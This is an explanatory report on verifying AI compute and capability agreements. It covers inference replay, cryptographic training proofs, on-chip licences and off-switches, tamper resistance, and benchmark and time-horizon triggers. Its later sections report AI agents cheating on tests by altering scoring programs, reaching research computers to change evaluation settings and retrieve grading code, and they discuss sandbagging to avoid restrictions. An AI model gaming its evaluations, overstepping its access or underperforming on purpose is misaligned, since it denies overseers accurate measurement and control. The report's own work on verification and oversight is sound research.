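A developer could declare a cluster for inference and use it for training. To check the declaration, a verifier can rerun a sample of the recorded requests. Language models pick each token at random from a list of probabilities, but the choice depends on a seed. A verifier who runs the same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore get nearly the same tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that checking is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process it in one pass.

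When tokens differ, the verifier has to decide whether rounding explains the difference. *DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to distinguish harmless noise from a different model or different settings. With only about 300 tokens, the test can tell a model almost perfectly from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers. Some earlier methods compare the model's internal values instead. Rinberg and colleagues object that a match shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that it generated it. This matters for detecting training because a developer could pass off unrelated data as the model's answers.

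Rinberg and colleagues measured how much hidden information could still leave a data centre in the answers of models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, they reduced this hidden capacity to less than 0.5 percent, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that stopping secret reinforcement learning would require reducing hidden capacity below 0.01 percent. If the two measures are comparable, the tested method would have to become 50 times stricter.

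Correct outputs do not prove that the chips did nothing else. A verifier could compare the arithmetic needed to produce all the recorded tokens with the chips' capacity, but memory speed usually limits text generation, so even a busy inference cluster leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase newly trained weights before they could be copied to the inference servers. The essay estimates that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work under such limits, unless AI greatly sped up the research.

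Another approach uses a structural difference between inference and training. Each customer's request can be answered independently, but a training run has to combine results from all its chips. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* appears to build on this difference. It presents protocols that test for a property inference has and frontier training lacks, without requiring developers to reveal confidential information.

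Checking inference could also help verify reinforcement learning, which proof-of-training-data leaves out. A verifier could rerun a sample of the model's attempts using the original random seeds and then recompute the updates that followed. The developer would have to record every attempt, including those that led to no update.

### Cryptographic proofs

All these methods require someone to see the developer's data and weights, even if only inside a sealed cluster. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The developer writes the computation as a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them, without revealing the numbers. Anyone can check the proof within seconds.

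Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that producing a cryptographic proof of one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. This is partly because AI chips are fastest with numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value in the step, and for a model with 7 billion parameters these values take up about 2.9 terabytes.

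| Method | Largest model tested (parameters) | Cost to the developer | Work for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion | Storing checkpoints | About 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining |
| Fingerprints and 1% replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | Reading a certificate on one processor core |
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion | About 5 times the training time | Recomputing each chosen step |
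| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the time of each step proved | Seconds or less |

Random sampling helps here too, but not enough. Recomputing 3 percent of a run takes 3 percent of the original compute, while proving the same 3 percent would take 30 times the original compute. To keep the extra compute to 1 percent, a developer could prove only one step in 100,000. These estimates assume that proving a step takes 1,000 times as much compute as running it, a figure that comes from fine-tuning that changes only a small addition to the model, whereas pre-training changes every weight.

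Proofs of inference are improving faster. One system in Xia and colleagues' comparison proves at most 174 tokens a minute (about three a second) for the tiny GPT-2, but the vendor Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single H100. For training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) saves time by proving only how well a model predicts test passages. The developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the passages, and the proof takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. It doesn't show how much compute or what data produced the model, so it can't be used to enforce a limit in FLOP.

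Ansari's survey places cryptographic proof-of-training among the least mature mechanisms. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic about it in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. At current costs, a verifier could apply recomputation to a frontier run, but not cryptographic proof.

### A correct record can be incomplete

A developer could pass all of these tests with an honest transcript of one training run without disclosing a second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats the accuracy of declared work and the absence of undeclared work as separate goals. Proof-of-learning, proof-of-training-data and zero-knowledge proofs check only the accuracy of declared work, because they start from a model the developer has chosen to declare.

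Shavit's design could also expose an undeclared run because it starts by inspecting the chips. The run would leave snapshots that match no transcript, and the developer would have to explain them. This works only for registered chips that run the required firmware. For existing chips, the verifier could use the network recording described in the previous section to check whether anything undeclared crossed the data centre's boundary. Neither method reveals chips in a hidden facility.

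### Who does the recomputing

A full transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want to steal. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep it secret. That may be reasonable for a national regulator, which can hire an auditor and prosecute leaks, but rival states would need something like the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

The site could be fairly small, since the cluster of 1,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw only about 1.3 megawatts. If the site reported only "pass" or "fail" for each segment, 300 checks would reveal at most 300 bits, too little to carry any useful part of a model. The site would also need hardware that can reproduce the developer's results, which would be harder to arrange if the developer uses chips of its own design.

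Each side would still have to trust the machines that run the checks. A hidden circuit could make a false segment pass, or store secrets for someone to collect later. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating each check on several different kinds of computer, so that a compromised machine's result would differ from the others. It also proposes wiping the computers' memory to remove any stored secrets. It recommends isolated recomputation for now, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they become practical.

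Software is easier to agree on than hardware because both sides can read it line by line before it runs. Lawfare reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated this kind of mutual inspection. But all three were willing partners, and rival governments would also have to agree on who makes the chips, who delivers them and who controls access to the building that houses them.

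## Chips that meter, license or limit their own use

Sensors, network taps and training transcripts give a verifier evidence about work that chips have already done. A hardware-enabled mechanism would build part of the verifier's job into the chip, which could count its own arithmetic operations, stop when an allowance ran out, or block fast links to chips outside an approved group. Such limits work even when no inspector is nearby, but the party under the limit has the chip in its own building and has plenty of time to attack it.

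O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that some of these mechanisms could be added through a firmware update, without a new chip. The table lists five designs.

| Design | What it adds | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused performance counters | Signed readings from counters already on the chip | Report how much each chip computed | Firmware can reach the counters |
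| Offline licensing | Firmware that checks signed licences | Stop a chip when its allowance runs out | One flaw in the firmware can undo it |
| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of small licence-checking circuits | The same, but much harder to remove | Requires a new chip |
| Interconnect limits | Checks on which chips can exchange data quickly | Cap the size of a cluster | Training methods that need little communication |
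| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A second processor in a sealed enclosure | Check or enforce many different rules | Complexity, and reliance on one enclosure |

### What commercial chips already do

Chip companies have built much of the technology needed for these controls for other purposes. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gives the example of the iPhone, whose chip blocks unauthorised apps. Intel sells some server processors with locked features and charges customers for a licence to unlock them.

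Nvidia's H100 checks the signature on its firmware and rejects versions older than a stored minimum, a feature called rollback protection. Nvidia's networking documentation lists a public web service that supplies the certificates needed for attestation. Some of the newer Blackwell products offer confidential computing, which hides code and data from whoever runs the machine. Nvidia's *Hardware Infrastructure* says confidential computing on these products is nearly as fast as unencrypted work.

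None of these functions limits how much an AI chip can compute, and neither does Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software.

### Reusing the chip's own counters

The H100 already tracks its floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and data exchanged with other chips. Ansari describes how a designer could turn these counters into meters. The chip would sign the totals with its secret key, and extra logic could keep them below a maximum set by a licence. This is the cheapest design because the counters are already built into the chip.

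A chip's compute counter shows how much it computed, but not for which model. If 10,000 H100s share a run of 10^25 FLOP equally, each counter rises by 10^21. To confirm the size of the run, the verifier needs readings from all 10,000 chips and evidence that they worked together. A developer that reported only 9,000 of them would hide a tenth of the compute. The verifier could instead add up the readings from every chip the company owns, without having to identify which ones belonged to the run, but that total would include work for customers.

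Counting uses of a chip's arithmetic units comes closest to measuring FLOP, while counting clock cycles measures only how long the chip has been running. O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering several quantities, because an owner who falsified one would have to falsify the others to match. For example, a very low arithmetic count would be suspicious if the chip had run at full power for a month.

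Ansari considers reused counters the weakest kind of meter against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. They would suit a regulator working with cooperative cloud companies. They could also supply the signed readings that Rahman and Tajdari's detector of hidden training needs, but those readings would be only as trustworthy as the firmware.

### Offline licensing

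A meter becomes a limit if the chip stops at a set total. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version that existing chips might be able to run. A licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that grants one particular chip a certain amount of use. The chip does not need an internet connection, because its owner can request the file by email and load it by hand. The process has five steps:

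1. The chip starts up and looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity number, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If everything is in order, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter runs down as the chip works.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until it has another licence.

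Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last an H100 nearly six days at its top speed of about 2 billion cycles per second. In that time the chip could perform at most about 5×10^20 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would use up at least 20,000 licences. But the cycles pass at the same rate whether the chip is training a model or answering customers. Petrie chose to count cycles because every AI chip can do so and because this design is meant to turn chips on or off, not to control what they compute.

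Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues propose a milder version in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 working paper from the research organisation RAND. Under their proposal, a chip would fall to 1 percent of normal performance when its licence expired, according to Ansari. Ten thousand unlicensed chips would then do the work of 100.

Recording used licences is difficult in practice. Petrie suggests using the chip's electronic fuses, which change permanently when they blow, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 60 spare fuses and one licence per fuse, each licence would have to last a month on average for the chip to work for five years. A regulator that stopped issuing licences might then have to wait a month for the chips to stop. Turning a chip off also erases what remains of its current licence, so every restart would use up another fuse. Alternatively, the chip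 could generate a random number at startup and wait for the regulator to sign it. This requires no permanent record, but the owner has to be able to reach the regulator after every restart.

Owners might also stockpile licences to keep their chips running after the regulator stops issuing more. Petrie would therefore require each chip to attest that it has used its earlier licences before it receives new ones.

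The bigger weakness is the firmware. If Nvidia signed a version with a flaw, the owner of any chip still on that version could exploit the flaw indefinitely. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021. Within weeks of limiting how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model.

### Thousands of small switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the single check with thousands of separate ones. Each check is done by a "security block", a small circuit that controls an essential function of the chip, such as adding numbers or routing data. The block generates a random number, and the regulator signs it to grant an allowance of use. When the allowance runs out, that part of the chip stops working and the chip's results become useless.

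The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie prefers this to a remote "off" signal, because nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

The blocks take up little space. Each has roughly 40,000 transistors, most of them in the circuit that checks a signature, which needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion.

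Here an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, whereas finding one weak point is usually enough. Petrie is mainly concerned about a secret $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 per chip, about twice what the chip costs, so cheap methods that work on many chips at once are a greater danger than careful laboratory work on a few.

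Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough once designers add defences against power measurements and deliberately caused errors. If each block were five times larger, 10,000 of them would still use only 2.5 percent of an H100's transistors. The concern about power measurements also applies less to Petrie's main design, because the chip stores no secret, only the regulator's public key, which cannot be used to forge a licence.

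The secrets are kept outside the chip. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could license every chip, and losing every copy of the key would stop all the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign licences. Licences would last for days, so a network failure would not immediately stop the chips.

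The signing key would also be in constant use, which would make it harder to protect than one locked in a vault. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need about 230,000 signatures a second, which servers could handle.

Petrie would put several kinds of block on the same chip in case one has a flaw. Some would use signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. Others would work without cryptography, by comparing parts of a long secret number that the regulator also holds.

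### Limits on linking chips

Licences apply to chips one at a time, but frontier training requires thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. If each chip could communicate quickly with only a few others, owners could still run small models or modest experiments, but frontier training would be much harder.

In Kulp and colleagues' "fixed set", the manufacturer joins a group of chips into a pod. The chips exchange data at full speed within the pod and slowly with everything outside it. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip would check the identity of other chips before exchanging data, and a regulator could raise or lower the number of chips each one may connect to. An adjustable cap makes repairs easier, because in a fixed set someone has to be able to replace a broken chip without also being able to add extra ones.

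Encryption could enforce either version. If chips encrypt everything they send to one another, whoever distributes the keys controls the size of the cluster. Developers may want this encryption anyway, because it protects their models from theft.

BIS, the US export control agency, once asked for comments on limiting traffic outside a pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Ordinary training of a 10-billion-parameter model moves 20 gigabytes at every step, which would take 20 seconds over a single link of that speed and make training very slow. With the low-communication methods described in the section on undeclared data centres, the same model needs an average of 4 megabytes per second, or 1/250 of the limit. Even a model with 500 billion parameters would need about 200 megabytes per second.

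Limiting the size of the pod may therefore work better than limiting its outside connection. A model with 500 billion parameters needs the memory of about 100 H100s, so a developer with pods of 64 chips would have to split it between pods, which requires far more communication. However, the same model would fit in about 45 of Nvidia's B200s, which have more memory, so the permitted pod would have to shrink with each generation of chips.

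Interconnect limits are also easier to defeat than the other designs, because the owner may not have to alter every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry results between clusters meant to be separate. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other large-scale scientific computing.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

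Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more general design, which they call flexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned the work. Each AI chip, or a small group of chips, would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All instructions and data going in or out would pass through this second processor, which would do the following:

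1. It records how much the AI chip computes and, where the rules require it, which data the chip uses.
2. It exchanges signed messages with the guarantee processors of other chips in the cluster, so that together they can add up a whole training run without counting anything twice.
3. It signs a general claim, for example that a model took less than an agreed number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.
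4. If the parties have agreed to automatic enforcement, it blocks computations that break the rules.

If a separate circuit detects an attempt to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The rules are software, so the parties can change them without replacing the hardware. The guarantee processor might require an update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Because it accounts for all of a chip's work, it could also show that a given set of chips had never trained a model above some limit. Training transcripts cannot show this because they cover only the runs a developer declares.

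The guarantee processor can enforce only rules about the computation itself, not rules that depend on the user's intent. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for security flaws, where the computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Someone also has to translate each rule into a precise test.

According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the guarantee processor needs a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers, and enough speed to carry out its checks. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through this processor. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips, so even a small delay could matter.

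The enclosure must let heat escape from a very hot chip, and it makes repairs harder. False alarms must also be extremely rare. If one enclosure in a thousand raised a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about two a week. If each false alarm destroyed a $50,000 chip, the cost would be $5 million a year, plus the interruptions to training.

Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be simpler. A modified network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, and locks, seals and cameras could replace a special enclosure. These versions would be much easier to build, but a determined owner could also defeat them much more easily.

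### When the owner is the attacker

Most chip security protects an owner's secrets from other people, but a governance mechanism has to withstand tampering by the owner, who can open the chip, measure its power use and try again on another chip if the first one breaks.

Secure hardware has a poor record under these conditions. Intel's SGX, which creates a protected area inside a processor, has been broken repeatedly since 2018. In October 2025, academic researchers with physical access to an up-to-date Intel server recovered its attestation keys using less than $1,000 of equipment. This matters for AI chips because, in Nvidia's system, a secure area in the server's main processor checks the AI chip's attestation reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes a hardware security expert as saying that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a device built specifically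 to protect keys) they had obtained.

A stolen key does more damage in some designs than in others. With signed counters or a flexHEG, the thief could forge a report of any total. If every chip had its own key, the thief would have to extract each one separately, whereas a key shared by a whole product line would expose every chip in it at once.

States could also tamper with chips before installation, by having someone at the design company or factory add a hidden circuit that turns off the meter. Every chip produced would then contain the circuit. Petrie would check for this by taking apart and photographing a random sample. As with false training segments, inspectors would need about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of catching a change in 1 percent of chips. At $50,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost $15 million. Inspectors would also have to recognise the circuit among 80 billion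 transistors.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also points out that if the same chip is used for AI and for verification, strengthening its security might delay or change the whole product, which gives manufacturers a reason to resist. Separate equipment, such as the network taps and power sensors described earlier, avoids this conflict because it leaves the AI chip unchanged.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

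CNAS distinguishes three settings by how willing chip owners are to attack and to risk being caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, owners spend little on attacks and are very afraid of discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial one, they don't care whether they are caught.

Tamper-evident chips are enough for the first two settings, provided that inspectors can visit. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips secretly alters 10,000 of them to train a forbidden model. If every alteration leaves a visible trace, inspecting 29 chips at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips, they need to inspect 59 for the same chance. Even a state with an excellent laboratory would find it hard to alter thousands of chips without leaving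 a trace on any of them.

Tamper evidence is of little use against a smuggler, because no inspector will ever see the chips, or against a government that openly leaves an agreement. In those cases the chip has to resist the attack or stop working, which requires something closer to tamper-proof hardware. Export controls therefore need stronger hardware than a treaty with inspections does, even though a treaty partner may be a much more capable attacker than a smuggler.

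CNAS recommends reaching that level in stages. Firmware licences would come first, as an extra precaution for exports to places where diversion is likely. Tamper-evident chips would follow, and later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing. CNAS also suggests public prizes for finding weaknesses in the security features of current AI chips, which would be a cheap way to learn how far those features can be trusted.

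### Readiness and the chips already sold

In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering, hardware off-switches, hardware-enforced licences and flexHEGs as requiring research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari rated limits on links built into the chips lower, as speculative, and limits on outside network equipment as near-term. The near-term category also includes ordinary commercial attestation, but not a version that could withstand attack by a state.

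Firmware licensing could come sooner. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment perhaps a year. The estimates apply to a manufacturer that wants to implement licensing, and Nvidia has said publicly that it does not.

Secure hardware would take longer. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years of development, followed by about four years for the new chips to become widespread. If companies began in early 2027, the chips would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that chipmaking may stay concentrated enough to impose such a design on the whole market for only about as long as this would take. On the slower schedule, chipmaking could be too dispersed by the time the hardware arrived.

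Four years is a reasonable estimate for how long the new chips would take to spread if sales keep growing as they have. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, chips made before the change would account for 16 percent of it after two years and less than 3 percent after four. But the old chips would still exist, and the stock that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, is enough for 200 clusters of 100,000 each. An agreement that slowed chip production would also slow the replacement of old chips.

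Old chips can receive new firmware, but their owners have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a legal requirement, a condition for buying more chips under favourable export rules, or a condition of the warranty. Attestation could then confirm who had complied. None of this would work on smuggled chips, whose owners have no warranty to lose. At large declared data centres, inspectors could add seals and cameras to existing machines, which would make tampering easier to detect without changing the chips.

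### Kill switches and who holds the keys

Nvidia rejects any built-in off-switch. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), the company called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and noted that its processors also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It compared the controls to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

Nvidia also cited the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 that let officials read users' messages. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The case shows that a mandatory control can fail at its purpose as well as put users at risk.

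Some of these objections have good answers. The mechanisms could be limited to data-centre AI chips, which O'Gara and colleagues put at less than 0.00025 percent of all chips made in 2023. A meter or a signed report cannot turn anything off. FlexHEG's designers would publish the hardware and software so that buyers and rival governments could look for hidden functions, and they would keep the tamper response separate so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But a published design does not prove that a particular chip follows it, and someone who stole a regulator's keys might be able to use any off-switch the regulator can.

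Nvidia risks losing sales, because a buyer who fears that Washington could disable its data centres has good reason to choose another supplier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the company published its statement in both English and Chinese, soon after China summoned it over the H20. Export rules could also create the opposite incentive. CNAS (2024) recommends that the US Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. Buyers in countries that the US distrusts might then have to choose between a chip with a licence and no American chip at all.

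The hardest objection is that whoever issues the licences could deny them to a political opponent, a competitor or an entire country. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative for this reason. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse" and propose requiring several major states to approve every rule. They also suggest guaranteeing that no later update could block certain kinds of work.

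Chips that need regular licences stop working when nobody signs, so states that share the signing keys have to balance the risk of theft against the risk of a shutdown. If five states hold keys and all five must sign, a thief needs five keys, but any one state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, no state can shut down the chips alone, but a thief needs only one key to unlock them all. If three of the five must sign, a thief needs three keys, and the chips stop only if three states refuse. This is probably the best compromise, but it will not reassure a state that expects to be outvoted.

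A system that only verifies would avoid most of this. Petrie and colleagues argue that it would give governments no new power to coerce. It would reveal violations and leave the response to courts or diplomacy, which may be all that a treaty between major powers needs. Sastry and colleagues would reserve remote enforcement for cases where the expected harm is extremely high and a fast response is especially valuable. Chips at serious risk of theft or smuggling are the clearest candidates, because a regulator may never get the chance to inspect them.

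## Measuring how fast capabilities advance

Better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute, so parties that want to hold AI to an agreed pace have to measure capabilities as well as limit compute. The two most widely used measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and the time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the hours of work it would take a skilled human.

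### Merging benchmarks into one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Each one is informative only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks, using models that took several of them to work out which are harder. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. For each model and benchmark, the expected score is

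S = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch AI fits all these values together so that they match the recorded scores as closely as possible.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model at 150 on the index scores 50 percent, one at 164 scores 80 percent, and one at 174 scores 92 percent. If the steepness were 0.3, the model at 164 would score over 98 percent, and the benchmark could hardly distinguish it from better models.

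Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* scores models in arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. At the trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024, a five-point gain takes just over four months.

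Before using benchmark scores, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing earns zero, and corrects for faulty questions. In one part of the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, 43 percent of the questions were faulty. For some older benchmarks, Epoch AI relies on scores that developers reported themselves. Even an honest score depends on the test settings. Epoch AI has found discrepancies with published results and attributes them to differences in details such as prompt wording, which testers often leave out of their reports.

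Progress is also uneven, which a single number doesn't show. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in capabilities and found one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easy to train in those fields with reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically. Capabilities may not have accelerated as much in work whose quality is harder to judge.

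### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, developed the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task. METR averages the times of those who succeed (using a geometric mean) and estimates a time where it has no reliable one.
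2. METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps, and tunes the setup on a small set of practice tasks.
3. The model attempts each of the real tasks six times, within a limit on time and on the number of tokens.
4. Reviewers look for runs where the model cheated and correct their scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds where it crosses 50 percent.

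The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the time horizon, and b how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 75 percent of nine-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 percent reliability is under seven hours.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The people timed are new to the project, like a freshly hired contractor, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for three days.

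Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They needed harder tasks to measure this. METR (2026) had warned in January that its suite contained few tasks the newest models could not do, and by May it was marking any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

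### How far to trust the numbers

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler, a blogger who reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. But a systematic error as large as the difference in how fast people work would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

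The uncertainty is greatest for the best models because they fail few of the test tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, growing from the low end of that interval to the high end would take about 13 months.

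It is also unclear how well the results carry over to other work. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did.

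*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the time horizons Naam extrapolates are 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one implied by Google's. The gap is partly due to his method, since he infers the long horizons from scores on the Epoch index instead of using METR's measurements. OpenAI's data also depend on which tasks its researchers choose to give to AI. Still, METR finds that agents do worse on messy tasks, so a 27-hour horizon is a poor predictor of how well an agent will perform in an ordinary office.

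### From a trend to a trigger

A pacing agreement could use the time horizon as a trigger, with a review when any model reaches a set level. Suppose the level is 40 hours, one working week. With h at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon after m months is

h = 27 × 2^(m / 3.6)

which reaches 40 hours after about two months, in late January 2027. If the parties test in November and then every six months, the November test finds nothing above the trigger. By the next test, in May, the horizon has doubled 1.67 times and stands at 86 hours. The review starts four months late, with models that can do tasks more than twice as long as the agreed level.

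The table gives the growth between tests at this rate and at twice this rate.

| Time between tests | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 3 months | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 6 months | 3.2× | 10× |
| 12 months | 10× | 102× |

The parties could test more often, although METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model, or they could add a safety margin. With tests every six months, they would have to set the trigger at about 12.6 hours to be sure of starting a review before models reach a 40-hour horizon, and public models have already passed that trigger. Fixed test dates also work poorly because capabilities jump when new models arrive. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. Requiring a test before any new model is used, inside or outside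 the company, would tie testing to these jumps.

Measurement error also complicates the trigger. With an error of a factor of 2.3, a model with a true horizon of 40 hours could be measured at anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. This matters less if the parties define the trigger by a particular set of tasks and human completion times, because an error in those times would then affect every model alike. But they would have to replace the tasks as models improved, and each time they would have to argue again about where to set the trigger.

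### What public scores leave out

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, scores for public models could level off while capabilities kept rising.

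The size of the gap is uncertain. METR published a graph of Anthropic's models, including some never released, on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that two of these internal models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the recent trend. That is hard to reconcile with "far more powerful", unless Axios's sources meant newer models or abilities that the index misses. Still, unreleased models can affect conclusions about the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal ones rule this out.

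The developer can also give its models better tools and far more computing time than a tester can afford. A score depends on the scaffold and token limit as well as the model's weights, so raising the limit may raise the score. METR therefore checks whether each model had enough tokens. A pacing agreement would have to specify the token limit, and probably require testing at several limits to see whether the score was still rising.

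Models sometimes cheat on tests, for example by finding the answer key or altering the scoring program, which makes them look more capable than they are. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, five of its agents used other agents' work during a cybersecurity test to reach the company's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Reviewers can correct for cheating they notice. However, breaking into the grader is itself a capability, so a verifier should record it separately rather than only marking the run as a failure.

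Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, makes a model look less capable than it is. A model may do badly on purpose if it can tell that a high score would lead to restrictions. A developer could also train it to fail certain tests, give testers an early version, or withhold the scaffold that works best. Most companies now want high scores because they help sell the product. Under a cap on capability, a developer near the limit would want low scores, so honest reporting in the past would be weak evidence of honest reporting then. Testers could compare the model's test results with its performance in ordinary use, or train it briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, but both checks require more access than the public product provides.

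### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

If AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI, progress could accelerate between one test and the next. This process, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one, is called recursive self-improvement. A verifier would want to monitor the research as well as the finished models to detect it early.

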